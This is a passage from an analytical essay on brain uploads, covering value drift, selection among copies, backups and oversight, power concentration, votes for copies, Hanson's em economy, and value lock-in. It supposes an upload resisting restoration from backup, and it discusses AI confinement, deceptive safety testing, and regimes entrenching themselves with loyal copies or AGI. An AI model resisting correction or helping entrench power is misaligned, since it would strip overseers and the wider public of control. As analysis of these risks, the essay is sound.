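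Fun may not survive among uploads, because they may have less use for it. People dance and tell jokes partly to show off qualities that are otherwise hard to see, as a peacock does with its tail. Bostrom doubts that uploads would need to, because they don't reproduce sexually and an auditor could inspect a mind directly and certify what it can do. Some ways of showing off, such as gang violence, are also not worth saving.

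Bostrom claims only that we have no good reason to assume evolution will go well, not that either scenario will happen. Checking every copy against its original would prevent accidental mutations, but not the changes that come from learning, enhancement or new combinations of modules. It also wouldn't help with people who would gladly give up all leisure to multiply, and he is sure some such people already exist.

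His remedy is to change which variants succeed, for instance by taxing those that crowd out everybody else. In the model above, cutting the variant's copies by 4.8 per cent each round would cancel its advantage exactly. But a country that did this would grow more slowly than a neighbour that didn't, and selection would start again between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution for long. Bayesian Investor's *Ems evolve* (2017) similarly argues that these worries depend on control being so decentralised that a central government might be unable to enforce its rules.

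This puts premise 4 in tension with premise 5. Cortese wants many independent minds so that no one can dominate, but selection acts on just such a population. They don't strictly contradict each other, because Bostrom's singleton could be a democracy, or even a moral code that everyone upholds. But to satisfy both premises, people would have to share power widely and still be able to stop any group from breaking the rules.

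### The firm that redesigns its minds

Selection among copies can happen without anyone planning it, but a firm could also redesign minds on purpose. The commenter who imagined minds that could hold a million items in working memory also imagined that they would grasp advanced mathematics intuitively and be able to split into several personalities and merge again. A firm that employed ordinary uploads would have to compete with these redesigned minds.

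The rival firm could build such a mind in steps, starting with Ann's upload. It could first enlarge the upload's memory, which Ann might welcome, then remove her boredom, and later remove the love for her daughter that distracts her from work. Each step would make her more profitable, and an upload that refused would lose its job to one that agreed.

Wyeth's hope that a modest lead would be enough for the uploads depends on how little staying human slows their growth. Suppose the firm with human minds starts ten times larger and grows by 10 per cent a year, while its rival grows by 20 per cent. The rival overtakes it after 27 years. If the rival grows by only 11 per cent, this takes about 250 years. If the uploads run fast, either period might take much less calendar time. A lead therefore gives the firm time, which it has to use to stop its rival or eliminate the slowdown.

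Bostrom allows that the parts of a mind may have to fit together so closely that nobody can usefully swap them, in which case something like a whole human mind could be the most efficient design. He sees no strong reason to believe this, since human minds had to fit inside skulls and run on neurons, and uploads don't. He also points out that competition can do harm before anybody has lost, because uploads who expect to fall behind may give up their hobbies and friendships.

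### Whether a changed mind can judge its own change

Wyeth responds to worries about drift by saying that people usually endorse how their values have changed. He also feels protective and affectionate towards the person he was 10 or 15 years ago, and finds it hard to imagine hating that person enough to want him dead.

The commenter who had raised the worry was unconvinced. He guessed that about 70 per cent of this endorsement is a tautology, because people value what they now value, and that another 20 per cent is people justifying their decisions afterwards. He thought the earlier person would really have approved of the change in only the remaining 10 per cent. The numbers are invented, but he is right about the tautology. An upload that had slowly become cruel would approve of its cruelty, so its approval is no evidence that the change was good.

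People can also fail to notice that they have changed. *Becoming more oneself?* describes a study by Pham and colleagues, who tested 40 Parkinson's patients before deep brain stimulation and three months after it. Close relatives reported that the patients had become worse at thinking ahead, while the patients rated themselves as unchanged. Relatives can be wrong too, especially if they are exhausted by caregiving. Still, if an upload edited itself and then said it felt fine, that would be weak evidence that it hadn't changed.

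Ann could decide before the scan which changes she would accept, but people are poor at predicting how they will change. In a 2013 study of more than 19,000 people, Jordi Quoidbach and colleagues found that people expected their values and tastes to change much less over the next ten years than people ten years older said theirs had over the last ten. Ann might also forbid changes that would do her good.

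Some drift is moral progress. Many people who once thought homosexuality wicked no longer do, and Vaisey and Kiley mention gay rights as one of the exceptions in earlier research, an issue on which adults did seem to be changing their minds. Freezing an upload's values would prevent progress of this kind as well as corruption. Allowing progress requires telling it apart from corruption, and neither the earlier Ann nor the later one can do that fairly by asking whether she likes the result.

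How a change in values came about is a better guide to whether it is progress. If Ann's upload changes its mind about animals after learning what they can feel, it has a reason it can explain to others. If it changes its mind because an edit weakened its disgust, or because the uploads who disagreed left fewer copies, no one has learned anything about animals, and the change could be progress only by luck.

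Uploads could test this in a way that people can't. Technicians could wake a copy of Ann saved before the change, give it the same facts and arguments, and see whether it comes to agree. The copy would not have had the power or the edit, so its agreement would suggest that the facts and arguments changed Ann's mind. The test is weaker when the upload is much cleverer than the copy, because the upload might be able to persuade the copy of anything. And if the new view rests on 30 years of experience, the copy may be unable to understand it without living through something similar, by which time its own values may have drifted too.

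### Backups, slow running and review

The most obvious defence against value drift is a backup, because it never changes. Someone could run Ann's upload for one subjective year, which takes less than nine hours at a factor of 1,000, then delete that copy and restart from the backup. Her values would never have more than a year to drift, but each restart would also erase everything she had learned that year. She could leave notes for the next version, though each version would have more to read than the last and less of its year left for work. Restarting suits short, separate tasks much better than it suits solving alignment.

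Technicians could instead keep the upload running and restore the backup only if something went wrong. This works only if somebody notices in time and has the power to act. An upload whose values have changed may see restoration as its own death and resist it, which becomes easier as it makes itself more useful.

Running uploads slowly gives other people time to notice changes in the uploads' values. At human speed, Ann's upload would take 34 calendar years to experience 34 years, and her friends could talk to it every week. But people wanted uploads largely for their speed. Running them slowly makes sense if governments have paused AI, or for a few uploads in positions of trust, but it makes much less sense in a race.

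Other copies of Ann could keep up with a fast upload and would know her well. But they would be poor inspectors if they had lived through the same things as the upload, since they might have drifted in the same direction. They would also have to compare the upload with the Ann who was scanned. If they compared each version only with the one before, they could pass a thousand edits in a row, each at a correlation of 0.999. A good arrangement might combine copies that have led different lives with a saved copy that wakes from time to time to check the total change.

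None of these checks would detect selection, because each individual upload would pass them. Inspectors would have to count the copies of each kind of upload and find out what most of the population now wants, then persuade the most numerous kind to accept limits on copying. If each copy has one vote, that kind would have a majority after 95 rounds.

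## Who is uploaded, who is not, and who holds power

Premise 5 requires enough people to share in the power that uploads gain. "Enough" is vague, but a few hundred people controlling everyone else's future would fall well short of the argument's goal, which is for humans to keep control of their own future. The premise is hard to satisfy because the first uploads, or whoever owns their computers, would have a lead that could grow very quickly.

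### How a small lead grows

A thousand copies of one engineer, each running 1,000 times faster than a human, would do a million person-years of work in a calendar year, as much as 25,000 people do in 40 years.

The cost of hardware would limit who could run many fast uploads. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a faster mind needs more hardware, and they cite an estimate by Hanson that doubling the speed would at first roughly double the cost. At that rate, a thousand copies running at 1,000 times natural speed would need about a million times as much hardware as one copy at natural speed. The lowest price in the 2026 memo on emulation and AI was $20,000 an hour for one upload. Even if the upload did five hours of thinking in each hour, a person-year would cost about $35 million, and a million person-years about $35 trillion, or a third of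 what the world produces in a year. If hardware became 1,000 times cheaper, the total would fall to $35 billion, which a government or a very large company could afford but hardly anyone else could.

Uploads that earn more than they cost can pay for their own expansion. Suppose the leading group doubles its uploads every T months, and a rival starts d months later and grows at the same rate. The leading group then has 2^(d/T) times as many uploads as the rival for as long as both keep growing.

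| Rival's delay | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 4 | 64 |
| 1 year | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 2 years | 4 | 256 | about 17 million |

The last column is closer to a limit than a forecast, because people would have to build chip factories and power stations at the same pace. A rival might also steal the leader's methods. But even a modest lead would be hard to undo through ordinary politics. If a parliament spent six months debating a law on uploads, uploads running 1,000 times faster than humans would have the equivalent of 500 years to prepare for it.

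Uploading early would not necessarily protect anyone. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley imagines someone who has raised her IQ to 1,000 and is still helpless against a tyrant who has raised his to 10,000. He doesn't expect such a tyrant to settle for a virtual palace, since dictators also want security, admiration and other people's obedience.

### Choosing the first uploads

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare choosing whom to upload first to deciding what sort of god to have. They look for guidance in how people have selected judges, UN secretaries-general and the first astronauts.

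Feygin and colleagues advise against a popular election to choose who is uploaded. They would advertise around the world for volunteers aged 21 to 65 and screen out the obviously unsuitable. The rest would take a deliberately tedious series of personality tests, and the best candidates would then live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford. Their ideal candidate is happy, compassionate and averse to conflict, values independence and other people's welfare, and cares little about tradition or power. They would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, a conviction for violent crime or one of several psychiatric diagnoses, including bipolar disorder. They would also exclude the project's staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

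Living with the candidates would probably reveal more than the tests, but clever candidates who wanted power would know to behave well. The risk of choosing such a person depends on who applies. Suppose that the process passes every decent candidate and catches 90 per cent of those who would abuse power. If 1 per cent of applicants would abuse it, a group of ten successful candidates has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the prospect of godlike power raises their share of applicants to 20 per cent, the chance rises to about 22 per cent.

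An aversion to conflict could also be a weakness, because an upload who hates arguments may not refuse when the owner of the computer she runs on tells her to do something terrible.

Feygin and colleagues add that, without other safeguards, the first upload should be an experienced AI researcher, and that it would be better to upload a team of AI safety researchers together in case one went rogue. This is sensible, but it fits poorly with their hope for a diverse, worldwide pool of volunteers. It would also be hard to find safety researchers with no close ties to the project's staff.

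A team can restrain a rogue member only while the others have comparable computing power. If ten uploads each control a tenth of the hardware, nine can probably stop one, but if one secretly acquires ten times as much as the rest combined, the others can do little. Members who watch one another closely may still agree to favour people like themselves.

Uploading many people at once would do more to satisfy premise 5. Organisers could scan people over several years, store the scans and start all the uploads on the same day with equal shares of hardware. But if scanning destroyed the brain, the people scanned first would be dead until then and would have to trust the organisers not to start a few favourites early. Cost is a bigger obstacle. Schons expects human wiring diagrams to cost tens of billions of dollars each, even after the first ones. Even at $10 billion a person, uploading 1,000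 people would cost $10 trillion, so the first group would probably be small whatever its organisers wanted.

### Votes when a voter can be copied

Suppose a country has ten million voters, and one upload makes eleven million copies of herself in the week before an election. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate copying or give up the rule of one person, one vote.

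Dearnaley would allot votes by original biological person, so Ann and all her copies would share one vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar rule and argue that it need not discriminate against uploads, since the same rule would be fair to humans who could copy themselves. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, they say, societies would surely restrict how often anyone did it.

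Suppose that a million people upload and each makes a million copies, while eight billion people remain biological. If every mind has a vote, the trillion uploads have more than 99 per cent of the votes, and everyone else lives under laws made by copies of a million people. If every original has a vote, the uploads have about one vote in 8,000, although they make up nearly the whole population.

Sharing a vote is easiest to defend on the day of copying, when Ann's copies would all vote the same way. After two centuries apart, they may agree about nothing, yet each would still have only a millionth of a vote. A society could give each copy a full vote after it had lived separately for 18 years, but it would have to choose between subjective and calendar years. A copy running at 1,000 times human speed lives through 18 subjective years in less than a week, so counting those would barely delay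 anyone who made copies to win an election. If the rule counted calendar years, the same copy would wait 18,000 subjective years for a full vote.

Dearnaley gives a practical reason for granting uploads rights. He argues that as technology improves, a small number of angry people with technical skill can do enormous damage, so an advanced society can't safely oppress any class of people. One commenter wondered whether this would apply to uploads, since their operators could switch off troublemakers or copy them less often. This doubt is probably justified wherever someone else controls the hardware. Human workers have often won rights because their rulers needed them, but an upload has much less bargaining power if its owner can replace it with a more obedient copy.

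### Hanson's economy of uploads

Hanson's 2016 book gives the fullest description of a society of uploads, which he calls ems. In *The Age of Em*, a talk about the book, he says that this future is not certain but is plausible enough to be worth considering. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their field had come towards human abilities in 20 years, and they typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way. AI has since advanced much faster than that, so ems might always have to compete with AI for work.

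His central claim is that copying would push wages down to about the cost of the hardware. Suppose Ann's upload earns $50 an hour and costs $5 an hour to run. Anyone with a copy of her and a spare computer can make $45 an hour by putting another Ann to work. As more Anns compete for the same jobs, their wages fall, but copying remains profitable until the wage is close to $5. If the wage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers, it reaches $5 when there are 100 times as many workers. If their number doubled every month, this would take less than seven months.

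This requires competition among the owners of copies. If Ann alone could copy herself, she could make few copies and keep her wages high, as long as nobody else's upload could do her job. In a review for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan complains that much of the book's reasoning is not rigorous. But another Econlib article accepts the point about wages. It argues that Malthus's theory, that population growth keeps wages near subsistence, has been a colossal failure for biological humans but will hold once people can copy minds like software.

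An upload earning subsistence wages would have very little freedom. If it slept for 8 hours out of 24, it would have to earn 1.5 times its hourly running cost in each of the other 16 to break even, with no time off. If it earned twice its running cost, it could work 12 hours and have 4 to itself. An upload who insisted on those 4 hours would lose work to a copy who didn't, so competition would also change which values were common. An upload could not easily save enough to leave, because it would have to earn more than its rivals. Shulman and Bostrom also expect that there will be economic pressure to erase older minds frequently and use their hardware for newer, more productive ones.

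Hanson replies that such poverty is normal. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he says that almost all animals that ever lived, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, in effect earned near-subsistence wages. Anyone who thinks life at subsistence is not worth living seems committed to saying that most of our ancestors would have been better off unborn, and many of them would have disagreed. Uploads might also live more comfortably than medieval peasants did, even if they were poor, since a virtual house costs little and a virtual body need not get sick.

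This is a good reply to the claim that such lives would be worthless, though one could still prefer fewer, better lives. But it doesn't show that the uploads would have the agency that uploading was supposed to give them. A peasant's life could be worth living even though he had no say in how his lord ran the estate. Most of Hanson's uploads would likewise spend their lives working for whoever owned the hardware. The existence of a great many human minds would not mean that humans controlled their future.

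### People who stay biological

A biological person can't live on an upload's wage, because food and housing cost much more than the small share of a data centre that an upload needs, so what happens to her depends on what she owns. Hanson, quoted by Econlib, thinks the tiny fraction of future humans who are not robots might keep a high average standard of living on income from investments in a very fast-growing economy. But that average could be high even if many of them owned nothing.

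Governments could tax the owners and pay everyone a basic income. Shulman and Bostrom argue that minds that can copy themselves quickly would soon exhaust it if they had an equal claim. Suppose the fund pays eight billion people $10,000 a year each. If a trillion uploads join and the fund stays the same size, everyone gets about $79 a year. That might keep an upload running on very cheap hardware, but it would not feed a person. Paying according to who benefits most would be worse for biological people, since the money that keeps one of them alive for a day might run an upload for a year.

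Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could satisfy nearly everyone. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds, and giving humans 0.01 per cent and digital minds the rest. The third option is almost as good for digital minds as having everything, and could be very good for humans if digital minds made the world vastly richer. Humanity's 0.01 per cent would equal today's world output if the economy grew 10,000-fold, but only a hundredth of today's output if it grew 100-fold. In their later paper, they suggest more generous minimums, such as a tenth of all accessible natural resources and wealth for the humans who already exist.

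Any such bargain has to survive once the people it protects are slow, few and economically useless. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. They think shaping minds in this way could be defensible, but it would mean designing the values of powerful minds, which uploading was supposed to make unnecessary. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one mind that benefits unusually well from resources with a great many minds that benefit normally. The difference matters because uploads' claims would come mainly from their numbers, so limits on copying could protect biological people without anyone having to redesign the uploads.

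Even a generous income may not keep a biological person safe. Bostrom and Shulman point out that wars, revolutions and seizures of property might happen as often in subjective time as they do now, which would make them far more frequent in calendar time. If a society runs 1,000 times as fast as biological humans and has an upheaval every 100 subjective years, a biological person faces one about every five weeks, or 800 in an 80-year life. If she has a 1 per cent chance of losing everything in each upheaval, she has about one chance in 3,000 of getting through all 800 without doing so.

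Refusing to upload might therefore get harder every year. Dearnaley fears a society where biological life is only for raising children and people upload as soon as they can. Feygin and colleagues imagine that uploading changes from a luxury for the rich into a necessity for the masses. If the powerful no longer needed clean air or a stable climate, they might stop protecting them, leaving people who could not afford to upload to live with the consequences.

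People who upload late have better prospects than people who never upload, because they can run as fast as anyone else if they can pay for it. But if uploads run 1,000 times faster than biological brains, somebody who arrives ten years late joins a society with 10,000 subjective years of history, in which the earlier arrivals own the computers. She may have to work for the wages Hanson predicts.

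### Uploads that somebody else owns

An upload can be powerless even if uploads as a group do most of the world's work. Bostrom and Shulman warn that somebody could create, imprison, copy, torment and kill digital minds inside a private computer without anyone else knowing. Running an upload faster makes this much worse. If a thief ran a stolen copy of Ann at 1,000 times human speed and the police took a week to find her, she would have experienced 19 years of imprisonment.

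They propose that a digital mind with full access to a computer inspect it, report any crime, and then lose its memory of everything else it had seen. The computer's owner could check the inspector's code beforehand. This could protect privacy far better than a human search, but the inspections would have to cover every computer large enough to hold a mind. Whoever ran the system could abuse it, and a government that mistreated its own uploads would be inspecting itself.

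Mistreatment might also be legal. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation built by the company OpenMind in 2080. Governments have paused AI after a series of disasters, and emulation is a way around the limits. OpenMind's engineers start from averages of brain scans from thousands of volunteers, so Emma is incoherent at first. They adjust her by trial and error for the equivalent of millions of years until she can think clearly.

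To make her safe, OpenMind tricks her into believing that she has escaped, then erases her memory and alters her brain if she does something it dislikes. It puts her through betrayal and bereavement to test whether her goals stay stable. It also discovers that she is best at many office tasks when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. Customers can start to hire her after about ten million subjective years of this treatment, which take less than two calendar years. OpenMind later sells copies of her, including special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

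Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs her, including deceiving, brainwashing, confining and exploiting her. They argue that ordinary safety measures, such as confinement, surveillance and changing a system's goals, would be serious wrongs if the system were a person. They don't predict that a typical emulation would suffer all ten wrongs, or claim that nobody could make one safe ethically.

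Emma is not an upload in the sense that matters for premise 3, because she combines thousands of people and continues nobody's life. Ann would be in a stronger position, since she could negotiate terms before the scan and refuse if she didn't like them. But her upload would have to live with the terms she accepted, and Feygin and colleagues ask whether it would be bound by a contract it never signed. Bostrom and Shulman note another weakness of consent. If one unusually compliant person agreed to bad conditions, employers could copy that person until they had an enormous exploited underclass, all of whom would say they had agreed.

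Emma's story also shows why it is hard to be safe from uploads and fair to them at the same time. People who monitor, confine and edit uploads treat them much as OpenMind treats Emma, and whoever does the editing gains the power. Without those controls, everyone else has to rely on the uploads' good character.

### Whether the enhanced would become a ruling class

The philosopher Nicholas Agar worried that enhanced people would have too much freedom. *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) summarises the argument of Agar's 2010 book *Humanity's End*, which argued against four people, including Hughes. Agar thinks our values depend on the kind of beings we are, so we have no reason to want experiences and abilities that would turn us into something else. He also expects radically enhanced people to decide that what is good for them is different from what is good for us.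 Even if they were kind, he argues, we would lose our autonomy by living under the rule of people whose abilities we could not understand. Since nobody is obliged to create their own rulers, he concludes that we should prevent radical enhancement.

The first part of Agar's argument is weaker than the second. One reply, in IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, is that some things could be valuable to us, given our present dispositions, even if we could enjoy them only after enhancement. A child who can't yet follow a symphony may still have reason to want to. But this reply doesn't reassure people who remain unenhanced, and the second part of the argument is about them.

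Hughes answers that enhancement is gradual, and that eyeglasses, vaccines and cochlear implants changed what bodies can do without producing a separate species with its own interests. A woman who gets a neural prosthesis for dementia is still somebody's daughter, and still votes, pays taxes and grieves. People are enhanced one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate and fund. He thinks Agar's fears apply much better to superintelligent machines, which are arriving all at once, are built for profit, and aren't understood even by their makers. He would treat machine minds as a cautious country treats immigrants, granting them legal status only as they earn trust.

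This is persuasive for most augmentation, as long as everyone can get it. Gradual change can still produce a wide gap. If one group's abilities improve by 5 per cent a year and another's by 2 per cent, the first group will be more than four times as capable after 50 years, even though the change in any single year is small. Hughes has long seen access as the real issue, and predicted in an earlier piece that unmodified people would divide the world into those who wanted wider access to the technology and those who sided with corporations and governments to deny it, rather than into humans and posthumans.

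Fast uploads fit his answer less well. When Ann's upload first wakes up, she is as much somebody's daughter as Ann is. But at 1,000 times human speed, she would live through 4,000 years between elections four years apart, and she would not age or fall ill alongside her family. She would soon lose most of what keeps Hughes's patient attached to other people. People would know far more about where she came from than about where an alien machine mind came from. That is a good reason to prefer her, but it doesn't mean that they would remain her equals.

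### The same inequality with AI

Critics of uploading often compare the inequality it would bring with today's inequality, but they should also compare it with a future in which a few companies own very capable AI. A company can copy an AI and run it fast, just as it could an upload. AI workers could also push wages down towards the cost of hardware, and people without investments would need somebody to share the proceeds. Hughes argues that billionaires are already dangerous posthumans, whose wealth gives them mass surveillance, political power and control over information. His example is Musk, who spent $44 billion on Twitter. "Posthuman" is a metaphor here, but Hughes is right that power can be very unequal without uploads.

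Uploading would be worse than AI in some ways. Millions of people can use the same AI system, whereas each upload needs a scan of one particular brain. At $10,000 a scan, uploading eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, and Schons's estimates suggest a price about a million times higher. Uploads would also have their own ambitions, so everyone else would have to worry about the greed of a company's powerful uploads as well as that of its owners. With an obedient AI, they would have to worry only about the owners. Making Ann work all night would also wrong her, whereas it would not wrong an AI that feels nothing.

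The best argument for uploads is that they can refuse orders. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. An army of AI systems that did whatever their owner wanted would remove that protection. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want several groups in society to control autonomous military and security forces jointly, so that nobody can use them for a coup. Uploaded soldiers might refuse as living ones do, though the protection would weaken if their commander could copy only those who obeyed.

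Uploading could also put more people in charge. If five companies with 12 directors each controlled all advanced AI, 60 people would make the main decisions. A thousand uploads from many countries would be a larger and probably more varied group, though still a tiny part of humanity. Cortese's plan to raise everyone's intelligence together would include far more people, if it worked.

But uploads need computers to run on, and the AI companies own many of the largest. An upload who rented hardware from one of them would depend on it more completely than any human employee does, because the company could stop running her at any moment. Even a thousand uploads would leave the company in charge if they all ran on its machines. Uploading would spread power beyond the AI companies only if the uploads, or a public body that answered to everyone, owned the computers.

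## How uploading could fix values or rulers in place

Even if a public body owned the computers and shared power fairly, it could make a bad decision and then make it permanent. Premise 6 requires that people can still notice and undo such a mistake. The premise fails under lock-in, when some values or rulers become fixed for a very long time and nobody can displace them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes lock-in as a loss of uncertainty: powerful people might have ended up holding any of many different values before it, but only a few of those values have a realistic chance afterwards.

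### Why regimes and doctrines have ended

Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, and it lasted 12 years. Governments have fallen for several reasons, and uploading could weaken most of them.

Uploading could prevent the ideological changes that follow a ruler's death. Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An uploaded ruler would not age, and his staff could restore him from a backup if someone assassinated him. But Finnveden and colleagues also mention an analysis by Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power before they die of old age. If a ruler's opponents have a 10 per cent chance of overthrowing him each year, he has about one chance in 38,000 of lasting a century,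 even if he never ages.

Rulers also fall when soldiers and officials stop obeying them. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how uploads could prevent this. A government could save an upload that seems loyal, test copies of it in staged situations, and monitor their software for signs of disloyalty. It could then make enough copies to staff its army, police and civil service. After a short period of work, it would delete each copy and start a fresh one from the saved file, so no copy would have time to change its mind. There could be as many of these officers as there are other residents.

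The copies would have to accept being deleted. Shulman expects that some people would, either because they think another copy continues their life or because they care more about a cause than about themselves, as some soldiers do. He calls a group of such copies a superorganism.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with his own copies. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered. But Stalin would have been a poor choice to copy because his wish to rule was indexical. He wanted power for himself, so each copy might have wanted to be the Stalin in charge. A dictator who understood this would copy a devoted subordinate instead.

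Doctrines change partly because their founders are no longer there to explain them. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a technology they never imagined. MacAskill suggests that a government could enforce a constitution with an AI and reload the original version whenever it doubted that later versions were still faithful. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of relying on the Supreme Court. With uploading, a government could do this almost literally by storing the founders themselves.

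Uploading gives a regime less protection against foreign rivals. The Aztec empire, for example, lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. A regime escapes such threats only if it dominates everyone else, or if defence becomes so much easier than attack that nobody can conquer anybody. A group of uploads that grew fast enough might achieve dominance. Shulman adds that superorganisms might be more willing to fight for it. Ordinary people would be horrified by a surprise attack that would destroy the enemy but provoke retaliation killing 90 per cent of their own population. Loyal copies might consider those losses no worse than routine deletion.

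### What the argument says about AI and about uploads

Finnveden and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI designed from scratch. Their argument has three steps:

1. An institution stores a detailed record of the values it is meant to pursue.
2. It gives every essential job to AI systems that share those values, and keeps checking that they still do.
3. It uses overwhelming military and economic power to stop anyone from disrupting it.

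They claim that AGI would make such an institution feasible, not that anyone will build one. They consider the first and third steps solid and the second somewhat less certain. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop all economic and technological progress if necessary.

Uploads would be most useful in the first step, since a stored mind can answer questions that the drafters of a written constitution did not foresee. Finnveden and colleagues see two problems with using uploads in the second step: people have goals that refer to themselves, so copies may come into conflict, and people's values drift more than necessary. A government might edit its uploads to be more devoted or control them very strictly. But Finnveden and colleagues expect newly designed AI to arrive sooner than uploads, and its makers to have more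 control over its goals.

If they are right, refusing to upload anyone would not stop a regime from fixing its values or rulers in place, because it could use AI instead. But their second step works only if somebody has aligned the AI, which advocates of uploading expect to be very hard. In the world these advocates have in mind, people can copy minds but can't align AI, so loyal uploads might be the only officials a dictator could trust.

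Uploading would also give rulers a selfish reason to want lock-in, because an uploaded dictator would be there to enjoy a regime that lasted for ever. A mortal dictator would want such a regime only if he cared about what happened after his death.

### MacAskill's account and its critics

MacAskill brought the idea to a wide readership in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He compares history to molten glass, which people can shape only while it is soft. He thinks many moral changes could have gone differently, and that a dominant culture tends to entrench itself. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias) quotes him listing three ways people could use advanced AI to extend their values far into the future: creating AI agents that share their goals, specifying the future they want in code, or uploading themselves. MacAskill would prefer to remove the risk of lock-in altogether.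 In a passage quoted by Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he says that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, he wants open-minded and "morally exploratory" values to win.

In his 2025 essay, MacAskill explains how a temporary hold on power could become permanent, through what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders of a world government make themselves secure for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure another 40. After 20 such rounds, they would have ruled for more than ten million years. If each round had a 99 per cent chance of success, they would have about an 82 per cent chance of completing all 20. But because each round is twice as long as the last, the risk per year would have to halve each time, falling to about two in a billion by the final round. The leaders would need to keep finding better ways to protect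 themselves, and MacAskill expects superintelligent advisers to help.

Uploads might also edit their own minds to make their beliefs and loyalties permanent. MacAskill imagines a zealot who makes himself unshakeably certain of his religion, and a party member who makes his loyalty irrevocable to prove how deep it is. Communities might press everyone to do the same with any view they consider unacceptable to question. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, an online discussion of MacAskill's work, a reader doubted that many people would want this. He wrote that people get bored and crave novelty, and that it might be impossible to edit out that craving without damaging much else. He may be right about most people, but a few zealots would be enough to fix values in place if they held power.

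Hanson thinks MacAskill makes lock-in look too easy. Firms, clubs and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change. Software doesn't age, but it still decays as people modify it. A ruler who never died might likewise change his mind many times. In *Weak point in "Most important century": Lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky treats lock-in as one of the weakest points in his own argument that this could be the most important century in history.

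Hanson had earlier criticised Shulman's superorganisms in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. He observed that values are shared closely within organisms and small teams but much less within nations, which suggests that sharing them on a large scale is difficult. Frequent resets also erase what copies learn. If the copies last longer and learn different jobs, there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned in one mind. A state that kept resetting its officials might therefore lose to one that let them learn.

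This is a good reason to doubt that a regime of identical copies would come to dominate the world, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would last if it did. Once it had no serious rivals, it could survive despite being inefficient.

### Why copies protect a text better than a judgement

A stored rule can last a very long time because people can keep several copies and take a majority vote. Suppose each copy independently has a probability p of becoming corrupted before the next check. A vote of three fails if at least two copies are corrupted, which has probability

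3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If p is 1 per cent, this comes to 0.000298, or about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, at least three must be corrupted, and the chance falls to about 0.001 per cent. The last column below assumes that technicians hold a vote once a century and replace any bad copies.

| Copies | Chance that one vote fails | Chance of at least one failure in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | practically certain |
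| 3 | 0.03% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 9% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.3% |

These figures depend on the errors being independent. If a single event, such as a fire or an order from the ruler, has a 0.1 per cent chance each century of corrupting every copy, extra copies won't bring the risk below that level. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore store the copies far apart, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

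The same method would protect the file that stores Ann's upload, but not the running upload's judgement. A stored text is correct as long as it stays the same, whereas an upload has to change because it must learn about the cases it judges. Error correction ensures that the computer runs the upload's mind accurately, so if a persuasive speech or a century in office would change Ann's mind, it would change the upload's mind too.

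A majority vote among copies of Ann can correct for random drift in their values, but not for drift they all share, which would also make them poor inspectors of one another. If five copies serve as judges for a hundred years and all grow fond of their authority, they may vote unanimously to extend it.

The values of a judge just woken from storage would have had no time to drift, but she would still have to deal with new questions. Suppose Ann helps to write a law that gives every person one vote, and is stored before anyone has copied an upload. Two centuries later, officials wake her and ask whether a million copies of one person count as one person or a million. She has no stored answer, so she has to learn what copies are like, and her answer may depend on whether she first meets a lonely copy who cannot vote or a politician who has just made eleven million copies of himself.

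Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking several copies, briefing each one differently and letting them discuss the case. If their answers depended on the order in which they heard the arguments, the officials would know something was wrong. An institution that was very afraid of drift could go further and prevent anyone from investigating ideas that might change its values.

### How drift can lead to lock-in

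Uploads' values could change quickly and then become fixed, so it is consistent to worry about both. Suppose the first uploads, running fast and talking mostly among themselves, drift far from everyone else's values within a calendar year. They then decide they have thought for long enough, store copies of themselves as permanent judges and forbid further change. The world would be stuck with values that nobody outside the group shares, and that even the group did not hold a year earlier.

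Rulers and values can also become fixed separately. An immortal dictator might be impossible to remove but change his policies every week. A constitution might outlast thousands of rulers, none of whom could amend it. MacAskill cares much more about whether values persist than about whether a particular person or regime does. Both count as failures under premise 6, because people could not correct a serious mistake in either case.

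Unfortunately, the tools that would prevent drift would also help someone who wanted lock-in.

| Tool | How it limits drift | How it could support lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a backup | Undoes a harmful change | Erases whatever made an official doubt the regime |
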